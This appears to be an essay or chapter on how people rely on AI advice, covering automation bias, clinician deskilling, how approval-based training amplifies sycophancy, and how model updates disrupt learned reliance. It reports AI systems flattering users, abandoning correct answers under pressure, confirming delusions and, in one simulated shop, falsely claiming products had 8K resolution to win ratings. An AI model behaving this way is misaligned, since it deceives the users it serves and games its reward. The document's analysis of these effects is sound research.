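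Allan, Azcona and colleagues (2025), in *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, had 782 people pick character traits for strangers from their faces, first alone and then with recommendations presented as coming from an AI. Recommendations that fitted gender stereotypes made people's choices more stereotyped, and recommendations that went against the stereotypes reversed the bias. A recruiting assistant could therefore correct some of a manager's prejudices as well as reinforce them. But the researchers had decided whether the recommendations would follow or oppose stereotypes, and somebody would have to decide that for the assistant.

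### When to show the recommendation

The designers of a recruiting assistant can show its ranking before the manager reads the applications, alongside them, or only after she has made her own ranking. There is less evidence for the last option than one might expect, given how obvious a choice it seems.

Vicente and Matute tested a different kind of waiting, in which participants first judged a whole batch alone and after that saw each label at the same moment as its sample. The labels were probably easier to take in than 2,500 coloured cells, so people may have stopped looking closely. Glickman and Sharot, like Jones and colleagues, made people answer every item before seeing the AI's answer. Many participants still changed their answers, and in the face task their first answers drifted as well. Neither study compared early and late advice on the same items, so an earlier recommendation might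 have swayed people even more. One definite benefit of waiting is that it leaves a record of what the user thought, without which nobody can calculate a weight of advice or notice a drift.

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes a system that makes suggestions during the consultation, while the doctor is still gathering information and forming hypotheses. A suggestion may remind her of a disease she would have missed, but as with autocomplete, it is hard to tell afterwards which ideas were hers.

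Another option is to show the recommendation together with a reason to doubt it. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 physicians with AI training assessed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which were deliberately wrong. Half also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light and an accuracy score averaged from the ratings of three language models from different families. They scored 7.6 points higher than the others, with a confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9. The case-by-case signal may be what helped, since general warnings did little against biased autocomplete, but the trial tested both cues together. The signal would fail wherever all the models make the same mistake.

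The manager could rank ten applications herself before looking at the assistant's ranking. Her firm could also hide the labels on randomly chosen days to see whether she interviews different people.

### Skill without the tool

From late 2021, four Polish clinics used software on some days but not others to mark possible growths during colonoscopies. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared the doctors' unassisted examinations from before and after the software was introduced. Each of the 19 doctors had already performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before the software arrived, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after they had got used to it, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 patients they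 examined without it.

A fall of six points is large, but the two groups of patients were not randomly assigned. The later patients were slightly younger, and more of them were men. The fall remained after adjusting for age and sex, but the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of the patients. Other things may also have changed at the clinics over those months.

A more recent trial found no loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies. The doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 29.7% of patients before they had the software, 31.5% while they used it and 30.0% after it was removed. Among the seven less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the software, but after its removal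 the rate did not differ significantly from where it had started.

The Norwegian result doesn't refute the Polish one. For the six experienced doctors, who most resemble the Polish group, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28% to about 23%. The doctors in Poland alternated between days with and without the software, which may affect attention differently from using it for months and then stopping. But a commentary on a further study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, also calls the signal reassuring, so the evidence that AI erodes doctors' skills currently comes from one suggestive study, while others suggest the opposite.

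### Justified and unjustified reliance

Even if the Polish doctors did get worse at working without the software, their patients may be better off when they use it. Budzyń and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI assistance raised adenoma detection by 8.1 percentage points. A patient whose doctor finds an adenoma with the software's help has no reason to object to its influence on the doctor.

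People can learn good habits from software as well as bad ones. In the experiment with moving dots, working with an accurate program reduced the average error in people's own first estimates from 15.0 to 13.5 points. People can also miss the benefit of good advice by ignoring it. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a randomised study in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although the model performed well by itself.

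How often people follow advice is therefore a poor measure of whether they should have. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), a study of advice from several AI systems at once, uses two scores for cases where a person and the AI disagreed. One measures how often people switched to the AI's answer when it was right, and the other how often they kept their own correct answer when the AI was wrong.

Suppose a doctor reads a batch of scans for a yes-or-no question and disagrees with the AI on 60 of them. The AI is right about 40 and she is right about 20. She switches to the AI's answer in 30 of the 40 cases where it is right (75%) and keeps her own in 5 of the 20 where she is right (25%). The advice therefore raises her correct answers from 20 to 35. But she switches 75% of the time whether the AI is right or wrong, so she isn't telling good advice from bad, and she would get 40 right by always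 switching. Calibrated reliance, which means trusting the system where it is reliable and checking it where it isn't, would raise both percentages.

Both scores can be calculated only when there is a correct answer. The physics questions had correct answers, and a biopsy can often provide one for a scan. There was no correct answer for the pension portfolios, and there is none for the manager's choice between two applicants.

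## Why user approval is a poor test of a change

A company that updates a recruiting assistant has to decide whether the new version gives better advice, without correct answers to check it against. Users' ratings, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down below each answer, are the easiest evidence to collect. They arrive within minutes and come from the people the product is meant to serve. But they measure whether users liked an answer, and someone who asks whether to reject an applicant or apologise to a friend may like an answer because it agrees with her.

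### How ratings enter training and release

Approval training often starts by showing people two answers to the same prompt and asking them to pick the better one. Engineers use many such choices to train a second model, called a preference model or reward model, to predict what people will prefer. Its predictions supply the scores for reinforcement learning. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of conversations with Claude, notes that developers now also train on material generated from written principles, but that human feedback remains central.

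OpenAI uses ratings again shortly before release. When a new version of a ChatGPT model looks like an improvement and has passed safety checks, the company tries it on a small number of users in an A/B test and looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. If training has made the model more agreeable because people like agreement, this test will probably show the change as an improvement.

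### How a slight preference grows

Preference models commonly use this formula:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, and σ converts the gap between them into a probability. Equal scores give 50%.

Suppose a manager tells the assistant that an applicant with four jobs in six years is obviously unreliable, and asks whether that is right. Answer A agrees, while answer B points out that two of the jobs were fixed-term contracts. If raters prefer A 60% of the time, the preference model has to score A about 0.405 higher than B, because σ(0.405) = 0.6, where σ is the logistic function.

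Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out what training does with such a gap. In their idealised version, training multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(βr), where β is how hard training pushes towards high scores, and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. In the example, the raters favoured agreement by only 60 to 40, so each unit of β multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5. If the model agreed with the manager 20% of the time before this stage, it would agree 27% of the time with β = 1 and 56% of the time with β = 4, almost three times as often as before.

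The size of the shift depends on how confident the model was in its original answer. A model that agreed only 1% of the time would agree about 5% of the time with β = 4. Shapira and colleagues point out that the effect nearly disappears when the model is confident of an answer whatever the user believes. A model can rarely be that confident when the question is about someone's career or a quarrel.

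Training on user preferences doesn't always make a model agree with users more, even when most preferences favour agreement, because the strength of each preference matters too. Suppose an answer that agrees with the user competes with ten different corrections. It beats nine of them by 60 to 40, but loses to the tenth, which is unusually clear and tactful, 99 times out of 100. The average score gap, in log-odds, is then (9 × 0.405 − 4.595) / 10, or about −0.09, so gentle training would slightly reduce agreement.

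Shapira and colleagues tested how often publicly available reward models favour agreement with a mistaken user. They used factual questions to which the user had added a wrong belief, for example by suggesting an incorrect answer. For each question they generated 64 answers that went along with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with the models. On roughly 30 to 40% of the questions, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. Picking the highest-scoring answer from larger and larger batches made agreement more common on those questions and rarer on the others. Approval training therefore pushes only some answers towards flattery, but a user with a misconception can't tell whether her question is one of those affected.

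Shapira and colleagues also suspect that the bias is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt rates the answer, since that person may believe the mistake in the prompt. They haven't tested this, but a thumbs-up button collects that kind of rating.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew within days had added those ratings, users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down, to training as an extra reward signal. This was one of several changes in the update, which were meant among other things to make better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI came to believe that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The resulting model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

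Before OpenAI released the update, the standard evaluations, including those of the model's behaviour, generally looked good, and the A/B test suggested that users liked it. But no test in the release process measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time and the Model Spec explicitly discouraged it. Some of the experts who talk to each new model before launch said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though none explicitly identified sycophancy, and some were more worried about its tone and style. OpenAI gave the favourable test results more weight than these impressions and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

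OpenAI wrote this account within days of the reversal and didn't isolate the effect of the new signal, saying only that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. User feedback also helped expose the problem, since staff monitored it, among other signs, over the weekend after the release. Unlike a total of thumbs-up ratings, a written complaint can describe what is wrong with a model.

OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block the release of any model with behaviour problems, even if its A/B results looked good. It also planned to give long-term satisfaction much more weight when collecting and using feedback.

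### What people do after advice they like

The withdrawn version of GPT-4o was an extreme case, but milder agreement is common. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, March 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested 11 models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 11,587 queries. On average, the models affirmed what users had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did. Two thousand of the queries were posts from a Reddit forum where members vote on who is to blame in a conflict, and the voters had blamed the writer every time. The models sided with the writer in 51% of these cases. The models included GPT-4o, so the figures describe an earlier generation of systems.

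Three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people then tested how affirmation affects users. In two of them, 1,605 people imagined themselves in a conflict from the forum and read an answer that either took their side or disapproved. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns.

After discussing a real conflict, people whose chatbot had affirmed them felt more in the right, by about one point on a seven-point scale. They were also about 10% less willing to apologise, take the initiative or change their behaviour. In the imagined conflicts, this willingness was 28% lower in one experiment and 21% lower in the other. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, half of those the chatbot had affirmed apologised or admitted fault, compared with three-quarters of the rest.

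People preferred the affirming systems, rating their answers 9 to 15% higher in quality and reporting 6 to 9% more trust. They were also 13% more likely to say they would come back. Participants often described these systems as "objective" or "fair". Making the answers warmer or more neutral in tone didn't detectably change how sure people were that they were right or how willing they were to reconcile, and neither did telling people that a human had written the answer.

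The study compared affirmation with disapproval, so some of the gap may come from disapproving answers making people more contrite. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral version because readers often took neutral answers as approval. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) created one by adding a second step that removed validating language from the model's answers. In an additional experiment with 1,099 people, those who had a single conversation with the sycophantic system didn't blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than those who talked to the neutral one. Blame and willingness to apologise are different, so this doesn't contradict the earlier finding, but it suggests that the size of the effect depends on what the sycophantic system is compared with.

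Also, nobody knows who was right in the real conflicts. Someone who did nothing wrong has little to apologise for, and the affirming answer may have been accurate for her. We couldn't tell this from her rating, because people also rated affirming answers higher in the imagined conflicts, where the forum had judged them to be in the wrong.

### An accurate assistant with low ratings

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, measured accuracy as well as approval. They made four versions of an assistant from GPT-5.4-mini by changing its system prompt. The objective version had instructions to be respectful, put accuracy above agreement, and hold its position unless the user offered new evidence or a good reason. The soft-sycophantic version looked for reasons why the user might be right and disagreed very gently. The hard-sycophantic version put agreement above accuracy.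 The baseline had no extra instructions.

The researchers tested accuracy under pressure by asking each version factual questions, then repeatedly pushing it towards a wrong or different answer. They also described the same conflicts from both sides to see how often a version told both parties they were not at fault. The other columns in the table come from two studies with human participants.

| Version | Correct answers after pressure | Cleared both sides of a conflict | Discussions that changed the user's opinion | Discussions that lowered the user's confidence | Improvement in emails (0–5 scale) |
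|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | 19.4% | 36.1% | 13.9% | 0.34 |
| Baseline | 59.6% | 24.6% | 37.7% | 3.6% | 0.29 |
| Soft-sycophantic | 44.7% | 40.7% | 35.7% | 7.0% | 0.32 |
| Hard-sycophantic | 8.7% | 62.7% | 38.9% | 9.7% | 0.24 |

All four versions scored between 53% and 55% on a general-knowledge test without pressure. The hard-sycophantic version could therefore answer about as well as the others, but it abandoned its answers when the user objected.

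In the first human study, 200 people each talked to one of the versions about three policy questions: whether social media companies should moderate content more strongly, whether a four-day working week should become standard, and whether governments should ban single-use plastics. They then rated the assistant on five-point scales. The objective version scored significantly lower than all three other versions for respect and satisfaction, and significantly lower than the baseline for trust. It averaged 3.66 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the hard-sycophantic version. It averaged 3.76 for satisfaction, compared with the baseline's 4.41, and 3.73 for trust, compared with the baseline's 4.26.

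A company that relied on ratings would have rejected a change from the baseline to the objective version, which raised accuracy under pressure by 22 percentage points. The baseline's ratings didn't differ significantly from those of either sycophantic version, so the company would have seen no clear difference in a change to the hard-sycophantic version, which cut accuracy from 59.6% to 8.7%. With only about 50 people per version, the study could have missed a small difference in ratings.

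It is less clear whether the objective version helped its users. People changed their opinions in about 37% of discussions, and this rate did not differ significantly between versions. They lost confidence more often with the objective version than with the baseline, but the overall differences between versions in this measure fell just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. Someone who became less confident in their view on a four-day week might have heard a good counterargument, or the assistant might simply have been discouraging.

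In the second study, 198 people drafted two emails, one complaining about receiving the wrong headphones and one about noisy neighbours. They got feedback from their assigned version at least twice, then revised the drafts. The emails improved by about 0.3 points on average. People using the objective version added about 15 words, compared with about 7 for the soft-sycophantic one, but final quality didn't differ significantly between versions. An ordinary complaint may be too easy to show the value of criticism, and an AI system did the grading.

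Naveed and Fain also measured accuracy and approval in different tasks. No participant rated a version after seeing it defend or abandon a correct answer, so the study doesn't show that people prefer wrong answers. The system prompts changed the assistant's tone as well as its willingness to disagree, so participants may have objected mainly to the objective version's tone. If so, a company could raise the ratings by making the assistant more tactful, without making it less accurate.

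### How people rated real conversations

Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations from ordinary use of Claude during one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could distort what a user believed, replace the user's own value judgements, or lead the user to act against their own values. A smaller model filtered out irrelevant conversations, Claude Opus 4.5 classified the rest, and the researchers worked from summaries that protected users' privacy.

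The most common severe problem was a risk of distorted belief, for instance when Claude confirmed a delusion or made up information. It appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Anthropic puts the severe risk of distorted value judgements at about 1 in 2,100 and of distorted actions at about 1 in 6,000. At 100 million conversations a day, 76,000 would carry a severe risk of distorted belief.

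These figures measure potential effects, because the researchers couldn't see what happened afterwards. In 0.048% of conversations there were signs that the user had actually adopted a distorted belief, and in 0.018% that they had acted against their own values. The study found no such signs for value judgements. All of these are probably underestimates, since a person who regrets following advice may never return to say so.

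The same product's risk also depended heavily on the subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, such as whether a partner was manipulative, had a moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion. The figure was below 1% for software development, where people could run the resulting code.

Sharma and colleagues also examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations with a moderate or severe potential for distortion had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, in all three categories. Ratings were below average when users seemed to have acted against their own values. Some had sent a partner or relative messages that Claude had drafted, and then wrote things like "it wasn't me". But users who had adopted false beliefs still gave more thumbs-up ratings than average, presumably because they thought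 the beliefs were true.

The low ratings after regretted actions are expected, because the classifier identified these cases partly by expressions of regret. People who press the rating buttons may also differ from those who don't. Since nobody saw two answers to the same message, the data can't show that a user would have rated a more careful answer lower.

In a further test, the researchers used one of Anthropic's preference models, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, to select among up to 32 answers to each of 360 invented prompts. This selection did not much change how likely the answers were to encourage users to hand over their judgement. The preference model was less biased than raw thumbs-up ratings, but it didn't correct the problem.

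A company can make more progress by measuring sycophancy directly. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that the rate of sycophancy in relationship guidance had halved between Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, after the company added training data about personal guidance. Sycophancy also fell in other subjects.

### Better tests

One alternative is to measure the user's outcome separately from her satisfaction. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) did this in a simulated shop. A chatbot could see the features of three products, while the customer, played by another language model, had to ask about them. The customer scored 0 for buying nothing, −1 for buying something that lacked a required feature, and otherwise the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. For example, a customer who needed an 8K television and bought one for £1,200 when the cheapest suitable one cost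 £900 would score 0.75.

When the researchers trained a chatbot on ratings from the end of each conversation, satisfaction rose steadily while the customers' average result fell below zero. In one case, the chatbot claimed that two products had 8K resolution when none did.

The researchers then delayed the rating until the customer had seen a simulated outcome of the purchase. Satisfaction and results both improved, because false claims no longer raised the rating once the customer knew what she had bought. Liang and colleagues also report both improvements in a study with human participants.

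Delayed ratings work only if something happens in the meantime to show that the advice was wrong. The customer will notice the resolution when she turns on the television, but hiring decisions rarely provide such a clear test. The Claude users who had adopted false beliefs remained pleased with their conversations.

In those cases, researchers can measure people's beliefs and relationships before and after they use a system, and compare the results with those of people who used something else. Ibrahim and colleagues did this over three weeks with 1,364 people, randomly assigning them to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI system, or to none. Those with a system had 12 conversations about personal matters, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. People consistently found the sycophantic system more helpful than the others and felt better after talking to it, so it was the best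 of the three by an approval test.

People with the sycophantic system fared worse than the neutral group on some measures. They were less satisfied with their real-life social interactions (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), and by the end they were nearly as inclined to ask the AI for personal advice as to ask friends and family. These effects were small, and social satisfaction was an exploratory measure. Compared with the neutral group, they spent no less time with others, showed no less intellectual humility and didn't rate themselves significantly more favourably against the average person.

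On factual questions, researchers can also check whether people's beliefs moved towards the correct answer. Where there is no correct answer, they can test for consistency, as Naveed and Fain did by describing conflicts from both sides. Even a good system will sometimes clear both parties, because sometimes neither is at fault. But a system that clears both in 63% of cases is mostly siding with whoever is asking, and researchers can see this without knowing who was right.

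The company behind the recruiting assistant could use the same method, submitting each pair of applicants twice, with managers who favour different applicants. If the new version switched its recommendation more often than the old one, it would be more sycophantic, even if its ratings had risen. The company could also give the new version to a random half of its customers, record managers' rankings before and after the advice, and ask them six months later what they thought of it.

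These systems change so often that ratings delayed by six months would often describe a version nobody was using any more. Developers can run a consistency test in hours, before a release. Slower studies are still useful for finding out whether the quick tests measure something that matters to users.

### Whether ignoring ratings is paternalistic

A company that discounts its users' ratings seems to claim that it knows better than they do what is good for them. Someone whose father has just died may want comfort rather than a balanced review of how she treated him, and if so, she accurately reports what she needed when she gives a comforting answer a thumbs-up. In another experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 500 people tried three unlabelled systems, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. They were especially likely to say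 that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, which are reasonable things to want.

Researchers' own measures also contain value judgements, such as the assumption that people should be more willing to apologise. Sharma and colleagues partly accept this objection. They think each person has to discover their own values, so an AI system that substitutes its values for a person's can disempower them even when it is designed to help. They also acknowledge that the high ratings may reflect a lasting human wish to defer to someone else.

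The objection is convincing where people are choosing a style of conversation. OpenAI responded to its failed update partly by planning to let users choose among several default personalities. The objection is less convincing where people approve of an answer because they have a fact wrong. The customer who was pleased with her television wanted 8K resolution and wrongly believed she was getting it, so correcting her would serve her own aim. Naveed and Fain cite an international survey in which truthfulness was the value people most often said they wanted from AI.

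With a delayed rating, the user is still the judge, but she knows more by then. Later judgements can be unfair too. A manager whose new accountant resigns after a month may give a low rating to advice that was sensible when she received it.

It can be hard to comfort people without also endorsing what they believe. *Position* (2026), a paper that calls for language models optimised for well-being, describes reports of people who developed delusions during long conversations with chatbots. Relatives who read the conversations said the users had treated ordinary supportive remarks as confirmation. Users disagree about who is responsible. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), some blame the companies' wish to keep people engaged, and others blame users. One wrote of sycophancy, "Out of loneliness, you begin accepting it." Some had stopped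 having conversations with chatbots and used them only for practical tasks.

Approval training pools everyone's ratings and changes the model for all of them, including the 45% in the experiment who didn't choose the sycophantic system. This is another problem with the charge of paternalism. A manager who likes encouragement could still ask for it in her own instructions if the company left ratings out of training. But if the company trained on them, a manager who wanted the assistant to challenge her might get a more agreeable one because other managers had pressed thumbs-up. Her own ratings might not reflect the loss, since an update can also change what she regards as good advice.

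## What an update does to learned reliance

People who use an assistant every day learn where it goes wrong. After three months, a recruiting manager may know that her assistant reads employment dates correctly but often misjudges foreign accountancy qualifications, so she accepts the dates and looks up the qualifications herself. She learned when to rely on it by catching mistakes, but what she learned applies only to that version. If an update corrects how it judges qualifications but makes it misread some dates, she will keep looking up qualifications unnecessarily and accept some wrong dates.

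### When a more accurate system gives worse results

The idea that an update should fit what users have already learned comes from *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019). A shorter workshop version, *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, gives the example of a doctor whose software predicts, with 95% accuracy, which patients will return to hospital after discharge. After a year she has learned to trust it for elderly patients. The developer then releases a version that is 98% accurate but makes its mistakes on elderly patients, the group she has stopped checking.

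Bansal and colleagues tested this with a game in which online workers labeled objects as defective or not, with advice from a simulated AI called Marvin. The correct labels were random, so nobody could get better at the task. Players could only learn which objects Marvin got wrong, such as those that were both blue and square. Accepting Marvin's label earned 4 cents if it was right and cost 16 cents if it was wrong. Players could instead press "compute", which always gave the correct label but earned nothing. Marvin was right 80% of the time, so a player who accepted everything would break even on average (0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0), and only players who learned which objects Marvin got wrong could expect to make money.

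Halfway through the 150 rounds, Marvin's accuracy rose to 85%. For some players the weak spot shrank, for example from blue squares to small blue squares, and their results improved. For others, Marvin began to make mistakes on objects it had labelled correctly. These players did worse than people whose Marvin had stayed at 80%, because they had to learn a new weak spot.

The players saw the result of every decision immediately, and the errors followed a simple rule. A manager who rarely learns whether her assistant was right would presumably take much longer to adjust.

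### The compatibility score

Bansal and colleagues measure how well an update preserves what users can rely on:

compatibility = cases both versions get right / cases the old version got right

Suppose a user and an AI system handle 100 cases. The old version is right on 80, and the user has learned which ones. She accepts its answers there and handles the other 20 alone, getting 18 right, so the pair scores 98. The new version is right on 90 cases, including all 20 that she handles alone, but it is wrong on 10 of the 80 she trusts it with. Compatibility is therefore 70/80, or 87.5%. If she keeps her habits, she accepts 70 right answers and gets 18 right alone, so the pair's score falls to 88 even though the software's accuracy has risen from 80% to 90%.

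She would now do better by accepting everything, which would get 90 of 100 cases right. If she learned the new pattern perfectly, she would accept the 90 correct answers and handle the other 10 herself. At her usual success rate she would get 9 of those right, for a total of 99. Relearning is worth it eventually, but she loses 10 right answers for every 100 cases she handles with the old habits and gains only 1 per 100 with the new ones. She would need 1,000 cases with the new habits to make up for each 100 with the old.

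A different update could also have reached 90% by keeping all 80 correct answers and getting 10 of the other 20 right. Its compatibility would be 100%, and the pair would still score 98 if the user never noticed the change.

The score covers every case the old version got right, whether or not a particular user relied on it. If the score is low, someone who checks everything loses only the benefit of checking less.

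Bansal and colleagues also calculated the compatibility score for prediction programs trained on real data about reoffending, loan defaults and deaths in hospital. They trained each program on 200 examples and then trained a new version on 5,000. Performance rose in all six comparisons, but compatibility ranged from 40% to 76%. The lowest score came from a simple statistical model of hospital deaths. The new version ranked patients by risk better than the old one, but it was right in only 40% of the cases the old one had got right. Few updates to a working product involve 25 times as much data, so these figures may exaggerate the usual disruption.

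Developers normally train a new version without considering what the previous one got right. Bansal and colleagues added an extra penalty for mistakes on cases the old version had handled correctly. A modest penalty improved compatibility with little loss of accuracy, but pushing compatibility higher made the new version less accurate. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) fitted the penalty to individual users, which improved this trade-off much more for some users than for others.

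### Right answers that become wrong

Later research mostly counts negative flips, which are answers that were right before an update and wrong after it. *FlipGuard* (2024) traces the term to work on image recognition in 2021. The negative flip rate is 1 minus the compatibility score, so it is 12.5% in the example with 100 cases.

Updates to language models cause negative flips too. *MUSCLE* (2024) found rates above 60% for some combinations of update and task. Flips were more common when the new model was only slightly better than the old one. The rates for summarising conversations were high partly because even a small drop in a summary's score could count as a flip. The paper also describes a training method that reduced flips while mostly keeping the gains in performance.

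*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) reports that six updates to openly available models raised average accuracy by 4 to 29 percentage points but made some individual answers worse. One model correctly chose the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, but its successor chose the howler monkey. In five of the updates, the old version solved 43 to 125 problems from one set of programming exercises, and the new version failed 10 to 17 of those. The models were small, so the rates may not apply to the largest commercial systems.

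Users would cope better if they could guess which answers were likely to change. On multiple-choice questions, flips were concentrated among answers the old model had been unsure of, but this pattern was weaker in mathematics and weaker still in programming. Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. This helped only where it repaired more answers than it undid improvements, and they report a clear net gain in just one of the cases they discuss. The method also requires access to the old model, which many users can't count on.

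When an update changes which fact a summary leaves out, or moves an applicant down six places in a ranking, nobody can say whether a right answer has become wrong, so neither the compatibility score nor the flip rate can be calculated.

### Whether users notice a bad update

People tend to assume a new version is better. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, had 280 people train a program to play a simple game of collecting coloured balls and avoiding lava. In each of five rounds, participants corrected the program's moves and received an updated version. One group got each update automatically. The others watched the old and new versions play side by side and chose which to keep, after a warning that updates could make the program worse.

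Some participants watched the old and new versions on the board they had just given feedback on. When the new version was worse overall, they correctly kept the old one only 42.0% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance. Others watched a board where the two versions' scores differed most, and they made the right choice 72.7% of the time.

The two groups were about equally satisfied with what they had seen. The group who watched the familiar board felt more strongly that it showed how their feedback had changed the program. They were right, but that board wasn't a good guide to how the program would play elsewhere.

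A company could use the same method for a recruiting assistant by showing managers the ten past applicants whose rankings changed most, instead of a few typical ones. Managers would then see what had changed, but they would still have to decide whether it was an improvement. Hiring has no equivalent of the scoring system that answered this question for participants in Solomon and colleagues' study.

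### Update opacity

If the manager saw that an applicant had dropped from third to ninth, she would ask why. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (Hatherley, 2025) introduced the term "update opacity" for cases in which even an expert can't say why a system now gives a different output for the same input. In the paper's example, a doctor enters a patient's details and receives one diagnosis. After an update, she enters identical details for another patient and receives a different one. The newer version may be better on average, but she can't tell from that which diagnosis is right.

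Most tools for explaining AI systems don't help with this, because they explain only the current version. For example, a program might highlight the part of a scan that most affected today's diagnosis without showing what the old version would have diagnosed. Hatherley suggests developing explanations that compare two actual outputs, but expects that, like existing tools, they would only approximate the system's reasoning and might reassure users about a change for the worse.

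One objection is that this holds software to a higher standard than people. Doctors change their minds too, and official guidelines change without every doctor knowing why. Hatherley replies that people can explain themselves when asked, that minor updates can have dramatic effects on software, and that one system can affect millions of decisions at once. The reply about explanations is less convincing for a chatbot, which will readily give a plausible but possibly false explanation of a changed recommendation. The point about scale is stronger, because when one doctor changes her mind, her colleagues can still disagree with her, whereas a hosted update can change the advice they all receive on the same day.

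In *Update Opacity*, Ferrario and Hatherley (2026) describe three ways the problem can arise. Sometimes usable information doesn't exist, for instance because nobody ran the old and new versions on the same applications before withdrawing the old one. Sometimes it exists but the user can't get it in time, perhaps because it is in a technical file that only the provider's engineers can open. And sometimes the user has the information but can't use it. A note that the company has "retrained the ranking component on recent data" won't help a manager decide whether to recheck the dates, and neither will a 60-page report if she has to choose a candidate by five o'clock.

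These problems need different remedies, and a remedy for one can make another worse. Publishing every technical file would solve the problem of access, but it would give most users more than they could read.

### Disclosing only the changes that matter

Ferrario and Hatherley therefore propose telling users about an update only if it passes a threshold. Before release, the provider lists the qualities the system must have, such as accuracy, security and effective human oversight, and decides how to measure each one. It also sets limits within which the system counts as working properly. An update that breaks those limits needs a stronger response, such as a new assessment or a return to the old version. The disclosure rule covers updates that stay within the limits:

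disclose the update if Δ(measurements at launch, measurements now) > ε

Here Δ measures how far apart the two sets of measurements are, and ε is the threshold. The simplest choice for Δ is the sum of the differences.

Their example is software that advises emergency doctors whether to treat a stroke patient on the spot, transfer them to a specialist centre, or wait and re-evaluate. The hospitals' scanners receive new firmware, so the provider retrains the system on recent scans. Overall performance improves slightly, but the system now recommends transfer more often for some elderly patients.

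Suppose the provider tracks overall accuracy, the rate of false alarms and the share of patients over 75 whom the system recommends for transfer. At launch these were 91%, 8% and 30%. After the update they are 92%, 7% and 39%. The differences add up to 11 points, which exceeds a threshold of 5 and would trigger disclosure. If the provider had tracked only accuracy and false alarms, the total would be 2 points and the rule would not require disclosure.

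Once the threshold is passed, different people get different information. A doctor might see a short banner saying that transfer recommendations for patients over 75 may differ from before, with details one tap away. An auditor would get the full record. Ferrario and Hatherley think this would also help settle who is responsible when something goes wrong. In their example, four days after the update, a doctor follows a recommendation not to transfer a patient, and the patient deteriorates. The provider can show that the system stayed within its limits, and the hospital can show that it trained its staff, but neither can show that the doctor knew about the change.

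Using launch as the baseline can miss later changes. Suppose staff get used to a transfer rate of 39%, and a later update brings it back to 31%. That is only 1 point from the launch rate, so the rule may not trigger even though the staff's experience is out of date again. Comparing each version only with the previous one would miss gradual changes, because a rise from 30% to 33%, then 36%, then 39% never exceeds 5 points in one step. Providers could make both comparisons.

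### Changes of tone and values

The proposal is harder to apply when an update changes a chatbot's manner or values. The four versions of an assistant that Naveed and Fain tested did about equally well on general knowledge, so they would have looked nearly identical under a threshold based on that test. A provider that also measured how often each version told both sides of a conflict that they were not at fault would have found large differences.

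The rule can detect a change in values only if someone has chosen in advance to measure the right thing. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy when it updated GPT-4o in April 2025, and adding a threshold to its existing tests would not have helped. Tone is especially difficult to measure because it can change in so many ways. A company might measure flattery and miss a new habit of answering questions about divorce in a brisk, cheerful voice.

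Research on hiring and investment suggests what such measures can find. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) asked language models from five providers whether to invest in start-ups and how much. The pitches were the same, but the founders differed in gender, origin and university. Accuracy tests don't help here because nobody knows which of two identical start-ups should get the investment.

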